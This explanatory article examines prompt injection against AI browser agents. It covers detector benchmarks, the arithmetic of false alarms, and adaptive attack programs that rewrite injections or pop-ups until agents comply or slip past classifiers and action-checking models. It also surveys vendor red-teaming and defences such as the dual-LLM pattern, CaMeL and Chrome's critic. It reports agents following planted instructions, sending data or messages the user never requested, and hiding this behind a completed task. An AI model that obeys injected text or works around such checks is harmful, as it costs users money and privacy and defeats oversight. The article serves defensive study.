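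If an attacked page scores 2 and a copy without the injection scores −1, the detector has classified both correctly, with a wide gap between their scores, and the loss is about 0.28. If the copy instead scores 1.8, perhaps because the page contains many ordinary commands, the loss is about 1.68. The detector has then wrongly classified the copy as an attack, and the injection, the only difference between the pages, has raised the score by only 0.2. Training adjusts the model to reduce both errors.

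To scan a page, the text detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score as the page's score, so the position of the injection doesn't matter. The detector flags the page if its score exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each text view, using pairs from the training data.

### Scores when half the pages are attacked

Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard and sixteen other models on the remaining 9,175 pairs. The other models received written instructions for detecting injections but no training on the pairs.

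They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pages that are attacked. F1 is high only if both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pages that the detector flags. The table shows results for HTML. Its recall figures are approximate and are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

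| Detector | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 66.92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | 11% |

A classifier's recall means little without its false-positive rate. Haiku 4.5 catches as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard but also flags two-thirds of clean pages. Llama 3.1 raises few false alarms because it flags few pages of any kind. GPT-6 Astra has a higher F1 than Opus 5.5 but flags more than three times as many clean pages. A browser maker worried mainly about interrupting users might reasonably choose Opus 5.5, although it misses about a fifth of the attacks.

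BrowseSafe-Guard's lead should be partly discounted, because Chen and colleagues trained it on the same kind of data they tested it on, and several of them work at Perplexity, which needs such a detector for Comet. Zhang and colleagues said that most of the models they compared with their own earlier detector would match or beat it after the same training. The comparison therefore reflects the value of the training data more than the merits of the underlying models.

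Attackers can also write injections that differ from the training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained their detector several times, each time leaving out one kind of example and testing on it. The F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.905 in the ordinary test. It rose to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 on injections in unfamiliar places on the page.

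New kinds of attack keep appearing. Chen and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026. Their detection test replays each injection they found unchanged, while BrowseSafe-Adapt, an attack program in the same paper, revises injections until they work.

### What the scores mean when attacks are rare

Half the pages in the test contain an attack, but very few pages on the web do. The false-positive rate applies to every clean page, so when attacks are rare, even a low rate produces far more false alarms than detections.

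Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 1 page in 1,000 contains an injection. An agent that reads 10,000 pages would then read 10 with injections and 9,990 without. On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 10 of the injections and raise about 135 false alarms; GPT-6 Astra would catch about 10 and raise about 1,430; and Opus 5.5 would catch 8 and raise about 400. Only about 7 per cent of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would be correct, even though its F1 is above 98, and less than 1 per cent of Astra's would be. At this rate of attack, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for even half its flags to be correct.

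The true rate of injections may be lower still. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise roughly 1,710 false alarms for each attack it caught.

However, that count is a lower bound. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they could have missed injections that were disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images. They used Common Crawl, a public web archive that mostly lacks pages behind a login. Google, which also searched Common Crawl for injections, notes that the archive contains little social media. An agent that reads its user's email and forums may encounter attacks much more often than a crawler does.

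Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were not attacks on users. About 4,000 were attempts by websites to protect their content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to identify automated visitors. A classifier that correctly flags these could still interrupt a task that poses little danger to the user.

The pages Chen and colleagues collected suggest that a working product has the same problem. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, but only 58,036 of all the pages they collected passed the six-vote check. Even if the classifier had flagged all 58,036, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by that standard.

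False alarms matter more in a browser that blocks automatically than in one that only keeps a log. If a task requires visiting 20 pages and errors are independent, BrowseSafe-Guard would interrupt about 24 per cent of harmless tasks and Astra about 95 per cent. In practice, errors will tend to cluster on particular sites, so some users would see few interruptions while others would have an agent that never worked on a site they needed.

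Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector took Markdown as input and replaced flagged pages with a notice. It blocked 94.53 per cent of the original attacked pages, but also 6.93 per cent of clean ones. The agent completed 91.21 per cent of harmless tasks with the detector, down from 97.85 per cent without it.

A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. On Markdown, this lowered BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate from 7.40 to 0.88 per cent and its recall from about 94 to 84 per cent. In the example of 10,000 pages, the change would prevent about 650 false alarms but let through one more attack. Most users would probably accept that trade-off for a shopping task, but perhaps not for one that involved their bank.

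It can also help to send borderline pages to a slower, more capable model, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Suppose a browser used BrowseSafe-Guard first and sent Astra only the 145 or so pages it flagged. If the two models made independent errors, about 19 false alarms would remain, and the browser would still catch 9 of the 10 attacks. In practice, more false alarms would remain, because the models are likely to flag many of the same harmless pages. But Astra would have to read only about 145 pages instead of 10,000. That would save a lot of money, since Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages for BrowseSafe-Guard and $19 to $181 for the large commercial models.

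### How the page view changes what a detector catches

The scores above are for HTML, and a detector's results can change when it receives the same page in another format. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 falls from 98.29 on HTML to about 93 on Markdown, the accessibility tree and screenshots. Its false-positive rate on Markdown is more than five times its rate on HTML. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML, but Gemini leads on Markdown and the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scores 78 on its best text format and 38 on screenshots.

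Chen and colleagues kept only pages on which the injection survived in every view, so missing text does not explain these differences. The material around the injection does change between views, and it can contain clues. HTML shows that a sentence is inside a comment or has an invisible colour, while a plainer format may present the same sentence as ordinary text. On Markdown, recall dropped by 14 to 16 points for injections that gave the agent a new role, made claims about its tools or overrode its preferences. It dropped by only 4 points for those that openly told the agent to ignore earlier instructions, which are recognisable from the wording alone.

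Khodayari and colleagues found a similar effect on models that were only summarising pages. They gave 13 models the same 100 injected pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text and 1.1 per cent with HTML. Failed runs explain part of the gap. In a fifth of the HTML runs, the model produced no usable summary, mostly because the page was too long for it.

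A detector can catch more attacks by reading several views of a page, since they reveal different clues. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.70 per cent of attacks in its best single text view. The figure rose to 87.68 per cent when Chen and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model flagged it in any of the three text views. A browser that did this would also get the false alarms from all three. GPT-OSS wrongly flags 34.95 per cent of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone, so the combined false-alarm rate would be at least that high.

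The planner and the classifier in a browser may read different views of the same page. A classifier that checks only the HTML can miss words inside an image that a planner working from screenshots will read.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues tested whether a capable planner could recognise injections itself and so need no separate classifier. They ran fifteen models on the attacked pages in two separate tests. In the detection test, the model received a page and had to report whether it contained an injection. In the task test, it received the same page while carrying out a user's request, with simulated tools for opening addresses, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes. Another model then judged whether the tested model had followed the injection.

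The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15 per cent), the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to look for one in the detection test.

This percentage is easy to misread, because a model that flags nearly every attacked page will have flagged nearly every page whose injection it follows, even if it rarely follows one. The results for individual models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, and GPT-5.5 on only 1.97 per cent, although the two had almost the same F1 as detectors on Markdown. The rate was 15.83 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 1.59 per cent for Astra. A model's skill at detection was thus a poor guide to how often it followed injections during a task.

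The task test was also stricter than a test of whether attacks do harm, because the judging model counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format that only the injection had requested. The models were instructed to finish the task without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant than they would be in a browser that instructs them to stop and ask.

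The likely explanation is that the two tests involve different tasks. Detection requires treating every instruction on the page as suspect, whereas completing a task requires finding the instructions that help, and an injection can look like one of them. Even detecting the attack during a task may not prevent the model from complying. Khodayari and colleagues recorded six runs in which a model identified the injection in its answer and still complied, in some cases by switching to German or by returning the requested output with a warning.

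These results favour a separate classifier whose verdict the browser enforces. A warning that the planner can ignore offers weaker protection. The classifier could even be a copy of the planner's model, since it is used only to detect attacks.

Perplexity and Chrome differ in what they block when a classifier flags a page. Perplexity's design withholds the whole page, so a false alarm deprives the user of everything on it. Chrome's block, as Parker describes it, applies to actions, so the agent might still answer questions about a harmless page flagged by mistake. But such a block would not stop an injection that only changes a summary or a recommendation.

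## What happens when the attacker adapts

BrowseSafe-Guard catches about 98 per cent of the injections in its HTML test, but these are static attacks, which stay the same whether or not it catches them. An attacker whose injection fails can reword it, move it elsewhere on the page and try again. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to how the agent or its defence reacts.

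A score on static attacks does not set an upper limit on the risk, because it is an average over many injections and an attacker needs only one that works. If a classifier misses 5 per cent of the wordings an attacker might think of, the attacker will need about 20 attempts on average to find one that gets past it, and can then put that wording on any number of pages. The planner still has to follow the injection, but the attacker can test that too, in private, by installing the browser and running its agent on their own page. Each failure also gives the attacker some idea of what to change, so the search can be faster than blind guessing.

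Defences that had looked robust against fixed attacks have failed when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Nasr's team used reinforcement learning, random search, human-guided exploration and gradient-based optimisation, which works from the model's internal calculations. Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight of the defences against indirect injection that they tested. Two papers from late 2026 apply adaptive attacks to browsing agents.

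### Revising an injection until it works

Chen and colleagues published the attack program BrowseSafe-Adapt with the BrowseSafe++ test set. Each case combines a page from the test set, a user's task, a goal for the attacker and one agent. The agent works in a sandbox with files, email, messages, a persistent memory and invented private data. Chen and colleagues define success in advance, and an automatic check looks for it after each run. If the attacker's goal is to have an email sent, the agent must actually send it, not just claim that it did.

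The program first tries the injection from the test set unchanged. If that fails, the check lists the parts of the goal that the agent did not carry out. One language model then reviews the run and suggests why the attack failed, and another writes a new version of the injection. The second model may change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The program then resets the sandbox and runs the agent again.

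A search that only edits its latest attempt tends to produce near-copies. BrowseSafe-Adapt therefore keeps an archive of its attempts, grouped by strategy and by the part of the goal still missing. It favours the groups that came closest to success, with a bonus for those it has tried less often, and periodically returns to the original injection and the best versions so far. It stops at the first success or after 64 attempts.

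Chen and colleagues ran the program against seven agents, on 1,024 tasks each. Their attack success rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, so it applies to an attacker who can keep trying. It is much higher than the chance that any single attempt works.

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Revised, up to 64 attempts | Revised, goals that change application state | Revised, goals that change only the answer |
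|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

Static scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists revised injections. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe against the original injections, but the revised ones succeed on about two-thirds of tasks against GPT-5.5 and nearly all tasks against Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 does worse than either model against the original injections but far better against the revised ones.

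Some of the increase could come from extra attempts alone, since the original injection got one attempt and the revised ones got up to 64. If an injection works on 4 per cent of tasks, and repeated tries are independent, replaying it eight times would succeed on at most 28 per cent of them (1 − 0.96⁸). Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which starts at 4 per cent, revised injections succeeded on 78.91 per cent of tasks within eight attempts, so the revisions must account for most of the increase. For Sonnet 5, the figures don't establish whether revising helped. Under the same assumption, replaying an injection with a 2.05 per cent success rate 64 times could succeed on up to 73 per cent of tasks, well above the 30.66 per cent that the program achieved.

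Goals that change application state, such as sending a message or altering a setting, are the most likely to make the user lose money or privacy. They made up a little over a quarter of the tasks. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted them much better than goals that only change the answer, while the last four agents in the table failed to resist more than 80 per cent of each kind. The models therefore differ most on the more harmful goals. But an altered answer can still send a user to the wrong shop or hide a bad review.

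The program searched for attacks against each agent separately, yet it succeeded against all seven on the same 284 tasks. Those make up about nine in ten of the 314 tasks on which it succeeded against Sonnet 5. Some tasks are apparently hard to secure whichever model the agent uses.

These agents were simpler than the ones in commercial browsers. They were instructed to treat page content as external information, but as Chen and colleagues describe the set-up, no second model checked their actions and no user had to approve anything. The rates measure how well the models alone resist attacks, and a complete browser might stop some that got past them.

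### With a classifier in front of the agent

Chen and colleagues repeated the search against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page before the agent read it. The attack program counts a blocked page as a failed attempt and tries again.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% |
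| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The detector prevents about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the original injections, but only a tenth when the attacker has 64 attempts. The attack success rate with the detector on was 69.63 per cent after 16 attempts and was still rising when the search ended, so a longer search would probably have found more successful attacks.

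Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 used a page that the detector had passed as clean. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attack still succeeded, in some cases because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task, and blocking the page did that too. The detector lowered the attack success rate from 82.13 to 66.67 per cent when the goal was to change application state, but only from 98.00 to 91.29 per cent when the goal was just to change the agent's answer.

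The user would often see nothing wrong. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed application state, the agent also finished the user's task. A person who checks only whether the hotel booking went through would miss a message the agent sent along the way.

The detector did raise the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failed search as 64. Seven more attempts are a small obstacle to a program. The extra failures could give a browser maker more chances to notice an attack in progress, but only if the attacker is testing where the maker can see the flagged pages. Chen and colleagues built the detector themselves, which is a reason to take this unfavorable result seriously.

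### Pop-ups that look harmless

Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ openly give the agent instructions. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah, a different group from the one behind BrowseSafe, built their AdaptiveVPI benchmark around pop-ups that make ordinary requests. A pop-up might ask the visitor to confirm that they are human, sign in again or allow notifications. This is close to ordinary phishing, but the target is an agent instead of a person. The pop-up's button leads to something harmful, but the destination appears only in the page's HTML, so a defence based on screenshots can't detect it.

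The benchmark combines six pop-ups, ten websites and three harmful outcomes: requesting a file download, typing into a fake sign-in form, and granting permission on a page the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, one that receives only a screenshot and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of 540 runs per defence in which the harmful step happened before the defence raised an alarm or blocked an action.

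For the adaptive attack, the same model rewrote the pop-up's heading, text and button label and chose among a few background settings. It had a plain description of the defence and the feedback from each run, but not the defence's code or weights. It could test up to ten versions of each pop-up, including the original. The table shows the results for the defences that stopped a noticeable share of fixed attacks, plus one that did not and the average over all of them.

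| Defence | Screenshot and element list: fixed | Screenshot and element list: adapted | Screenshot only: fixed | Screenshot only: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks actions) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (examples in the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
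| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defences had stopped almost nothing even before the attacker adapted, so the average attack success rate of 92 per cent afterwards does not show that adaptation defeated them. The fixed pop-ups had already succeeded against undefended agents in 89 to 92 per cent of runs. Three detectors never raised an alarm on these pop-ups, and three sets of written warnings in the agent's prompt did not lower the rate. The benchmark is more informative about the few defences that worked at first.

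SnapGuard had the best results against fixed attacks, largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders pushed many pages below its threshold. An attacker who controlled backgrounds and wording could undo most of that protection. A developer who saw only the 15.9 per cent result against fixed attacks would have thought that SnapGuard recognised the attack.

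DeAction uses a better test for stopping an attack, which is whether the proposed action serves the user's task. A second model judges this from the screenshot, the task, a summary of the session and the action itself. It blocked many clicks on pop-ups about notifications and browser extensions, which had little to do with the task of finding a cheap hotel. After the attacker adapted, DeAction still did best on the permission pages, where attacks on the agent with the element list succeeded in 43.3 per cent of runs. But the screenshot contains the attacker's text, so that text reaches the second model as well as the agent. With the screenshot-only agent, ten rounds of rewriting raised the attacker's success rate from 60.9 to 88.3 per cent.

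DeAction also flagged a lot of harmless behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on clean pages and on pages with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the element list and in 5 of 60 with screenshots only. They had replaced DeAction's original model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

In-Context Defense places four examples of careful reasoning in the agent's prompt. The examples show the agent declining to enter credentials. After the attacker adapted, fake sign-in pages still had the lowest success rate against the screenshot-only agent, at 46.7 per cent. The defence worked mainly in situations that resembled its examples.

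Changing the fixed test set alone reversed some of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues also tried pop-ups from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench, which openly state the harmful request. On those, WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the attack success rate to zero for the agent with the element list. On the harmless-looking pop-ups, before any adaptation, WARD-2B let through 87.0 per cent of attacks, SnapGuard 15.9 per cent and DeAction 70.4 per cent.

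An attacker may not need access to the agent under attack. Zhang and colleagues took the rewritten pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs and tested them, unchanged, on agents with the same defences running on two other models. The pages succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average. Attackers can therefore practise on an open model before targeting a browser whose maker limits who may use its agent.

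The benchmark tested only agents running on small open models, used screenshots with a pop-up on top as its websites, and included no browser that people actually use. An attack counts as successful if the agent types anything into the fake sign-in form, even if the text is not a real password. But the attacker had only ten tries and a small model to do the rewriting, so a determined attacker could do better against the same defences.

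### Retraining a detector on the attack

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. This cut the attack success rate from 91.5 per cent to zero against the screenshot-only agent and from 87.0 per cent to zero against the other agent.

To test whether retraining caused false alarms, they replaced the text of the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. The original detector had flagged 1.1 per cent of these harmless pop-ups. The retrained one flagged 38.9 per cent with the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 per cent with the other. It also flagged more than 40 per cent of harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, where the original had flagged none. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Shops and news sites show them constantly, so a browser that refused half of them would be of little use there.

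The fall to zero started from 91.5 and 87.0 per cent, the rates for the fixed pop-ups, so the experiment apparently tested the new detector against attacks like the ones it had trained on. It does not show what would happen if the attacker rewrote the pop-ups again with the new detector in place. Any maker that finds an attack and trains against it needs two further tests, one with a new adaptive search and one with harmless pages that resemble the attack.

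### What the companies' own tests show

Browser makers also attack their own agents, and can use more information than outsiders have. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, repeating this several times before finalizing it.

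OpenAI keeps that reasoning from outside users, so its attacker has more information than a criminal using the browser would, which could help the company find attacks first. According to OpenAI, the attacker steered agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and had given it to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025.

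OpenAI did not publish a success rate for attacks before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. The company did show that the updated agent recognised the planted email and warned the user, but this was a known attack, and the update came out of similar testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new agent resists attacks in general or mostly the ones it was trained on.

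Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who has a more basic doubt. Eriksen thinks automated testing can catch obvious failures, but the underlying problem will remain until there are clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI would partly agree, since it expects attackers to keep adapting and says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly. Neither Parker's account of Chrome's defences nor OpenAI's account of Atlas gives a success rate for attacks.

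Anthropic does publish attack success rates, but they are easy to misread. With Opus 4.5, it published a rate of 13.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) quotes a much higher figure for the same model from one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models. In that card, browser injections succeeded in 49.36 per cent of scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

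The two figures for Sonnet 4.5 probably differ because the lower one is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the higher one is the share of scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeded (a "best of N" rule). Saban quotes the system card's rates without giving the value of N or saying whether the safeguards were on, and both can change the result a great deal.

If Anthropic ran the same test on both models, the fall from 49.36 to 1.29 per cent is a large improvement. But attacks in BrowseSafe-Adapt still succeeded against the later Sonnet 5 in 30.66 per cent of tasks. The figures are compatible because the attackers, tasks and definitions of success differ, and most successful attacks in BrowseSafe-Adapt changed only the model's answer. When the attacker's goal was to change application state, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 7.90 per cent. A low rate in a company's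 own test is good evidence that the model resists the attack methods used there, but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers' methods.

### Hand-written attacks on newer models

The best evidence that models have improved comes from Saban's benchmark. Saban, who works at Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems, wanted to know whether the techniques in earlier papers still work when a person writes them by hand. The benchmark has 793 episodes, each one agent's run on a task, across eight imitation websites. In 140 runs of multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's goal.

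With 140 runs, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Saban left out 18 other runs that had no valid target for scoring, including two in which the agent stopped working, as the attack intended. Most of the 793 runs used older models, which sometimes obeyed a notice telling them that a simple task was already complete. So the result for current models comes from a fairly small part of the benchmark.

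Their resistance did not depend on careful instructions. Saban removed the safety guidance from Sonnet 4.6's prompt, and in another version told the agent to follow any instructions or notices it saw on the page. The attacks still failed in both versions. The protection must come from how Anthropic trained the model.

This agrees with the first column of results from BrowseSafe-Adapt, where the original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. The two studies got different results when a program searched for better attacks. Saban used a simple program that added random strings of tokens to the hand-written text and kept any string that worked. It made five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and attack per model, and all 100 attempts failed.

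That attacker had little chance to adapt, because its only feedback was whether the agent had complied, and the agent never did. Saban describes it as the cheapest and most accessible attacker of its type, and does not claim that stronger ones would fail. BrowseSafe-Adapt, by contrast, checks which parts of the goal the agent completed and uses a capable model to work out what went wrong.

Saban thinks earlier papers reported high success rates because they used machine-optimised, often odd-looking text that safety training had not covered. BrowseSafe-Adapt supports the claim that optimisation matters, but suggests the text may not need to look odd. Its attacks are passages of page text written by language models, and they succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 65.23 per cent of tasks.

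How often agents fall for pop-ups depends heavily on the model they use. When Saban replayed pop-ups from VPI-Bench against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the agents tried to comply in 1 of 30 runs. In Zhang and colleagues' test of VPI-Bench pop-ups, the undefended Qwen agent with the element list tried to comply in 98.8 per cent of runs. AdaptiveVPI's rates of around 92 per cent should therefore not be read as estimates for the best current agents, whose resistance to rewritten pop-ups has not been measured. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to comply more often when the harmful text was part of the page's content, doing so in 5 of 20 runs, mostly by opening an address the attacker had supplied.

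The same models were much more vulnerable outside the browser. Saban also tested them as coding agents that load "skill files", documents with instructions for a type of task. One hand-written attack hidden in such a file succeeded in all 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6, and another in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. Saban attributes this to researchers and developers having worked hardest on attacks through web pages. If so, when a program combines a browser agent with other tools, a low attack success rate for browsing is little evidence of how secure the other tools are.

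Saban also checked whether anyone could repeat the headline results of six earlier papers on attacking agents. By Saban's count, four of the papers tested a model that its maker had since retired and did not release the optimised attack text. This count is a little harsh, because the audit's details suggest that three of the four also tested models that were still available. But Saban is right that the headline numbers need reading closely. In one paper, the 58.3 per cent figure was the share of agents that started to follow the injection. The share that went on to complete the attacker's goal was between 0 and 17 per cent, depending on the model.

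Saban wants researchers to publish either the attack text or the model that generates it, so that others can test new agents against the same attacks. But this also gives working attacks to anyone who wants to use them. Chen and colleagues accepted that risk for the injections they collected from live websites, which were already public. An injection that a program has just optimised against a current agent is more dangerous to release, at least until the agent's maker has had time to respond.

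## A second model that checks actions, and limits on which sites an agent may use

An attacker who can keep trying will eventually fool most planners, even with a classifier in front of them. Browser makers can limit what a fooled planner can do with two measures that don't depend on recognising the injection. They can have a second model approve each action before the browser carries it out, and they can restrict the agent to the sites that the task requires.

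Written warnings to the planner are a poor substitute for such limits. Using GPT-5.4-mini for both agents, Wang and colleagues compared SeeAct, an older agent, with BrowserOS, a newer one whose instructions warn it about prompt injection. They paired ten kinds of site that hold private data with five kinds where an attacker had planted text. SeeAct carried private data from the first site to the second in more than 80 per cent of runs for 32 of the 50 pairs, and BrowserOS did so for 21.

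### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, such as sending email, but never reads anything a stranger might have written. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

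The controller does this by giving each piece of untrusted text a name. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email on the privileged model's instruction and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display $VAR2. It never receives the text of the email or the summary. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model in one case, when the output is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list.

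An injection in the email can therefore spoil the summary, but it can't make the assistant send anything. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". He expected such assistants to be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The pattern also does not protect the content itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a reply to an attacker's email. The quarantined model writes the draft, so an injection can add private data or another injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

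### CaMeL and its costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addressed this gap with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with one of the paper's examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model looks up the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong person even though it follows its plan exactly.

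In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before either model reads any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes carries the notes' tag. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy, which might allow known contacts and require the user's approval for anyone else.

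An injection can't add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the steps never read the injected text. It can change a value, but only within what the policies allow. But someone has to write and maintain those policies, and users who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve everything. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems and says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, whose idea CaMeL builds on, calls it the first credible protection that doesn't just add more AI, but he doubts that ordinary users could manage security policies.

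A plan written in advance suits an assistant with a few well-defined tools, but a browser agent has to deal with pages whose layout it can't know beforehand. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The program calls a quarantined model to check what is on the screen, and the result determines which branch runs.

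These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for programs in AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tools have clear functions such as sending an email. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, frontier models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance when run with the system, although some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent.

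Foerster and colleagues also had to leave out CaMeL's policies on data. A policy can check who will receive an email, but it can't do much with a click at a certain point on the screen, because that click might sign the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Without these policies, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement without the attacker having to add an instruction.

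### What Chrome took and what it left out

Parker says that both proposals partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's second model. Much like the privileged model, the critic is a trusted component that does not read unfiltered page content. But it has a smaller role, because the planner still reads every page and chooses every action, and the critic can only approve or veto each one.

| | Dual-LLM pattern | CaMeL | Chrome |
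|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the actions | A model that never reads untrusted text | A model that writes the whole plan before any untrusted text arrives | The planner, after reading the page |
| Limits on data | Untrusted text never reaches the model with tools | A policy applies to each value, depending on its source | The agent may read and act on certain origins only |
| What an injection can still do | Change content and values, such as an address | Change values within the policies | Choose the next action, if the critic and the origin limits allow it |

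Chrome left out CaMeL's advance plan, interpreter and tags on individual values, so it can't guarantee that an injection won't add a step. A hijacked planner can propose any action, and the browser relies on another language model to reject harmful ones. That model is also built with Gemini and may share some of the planner's weaknesses. Without an advance plan, however, the agent can respond to unforeseen pages, which Foerster and colleagues' programs often could not.

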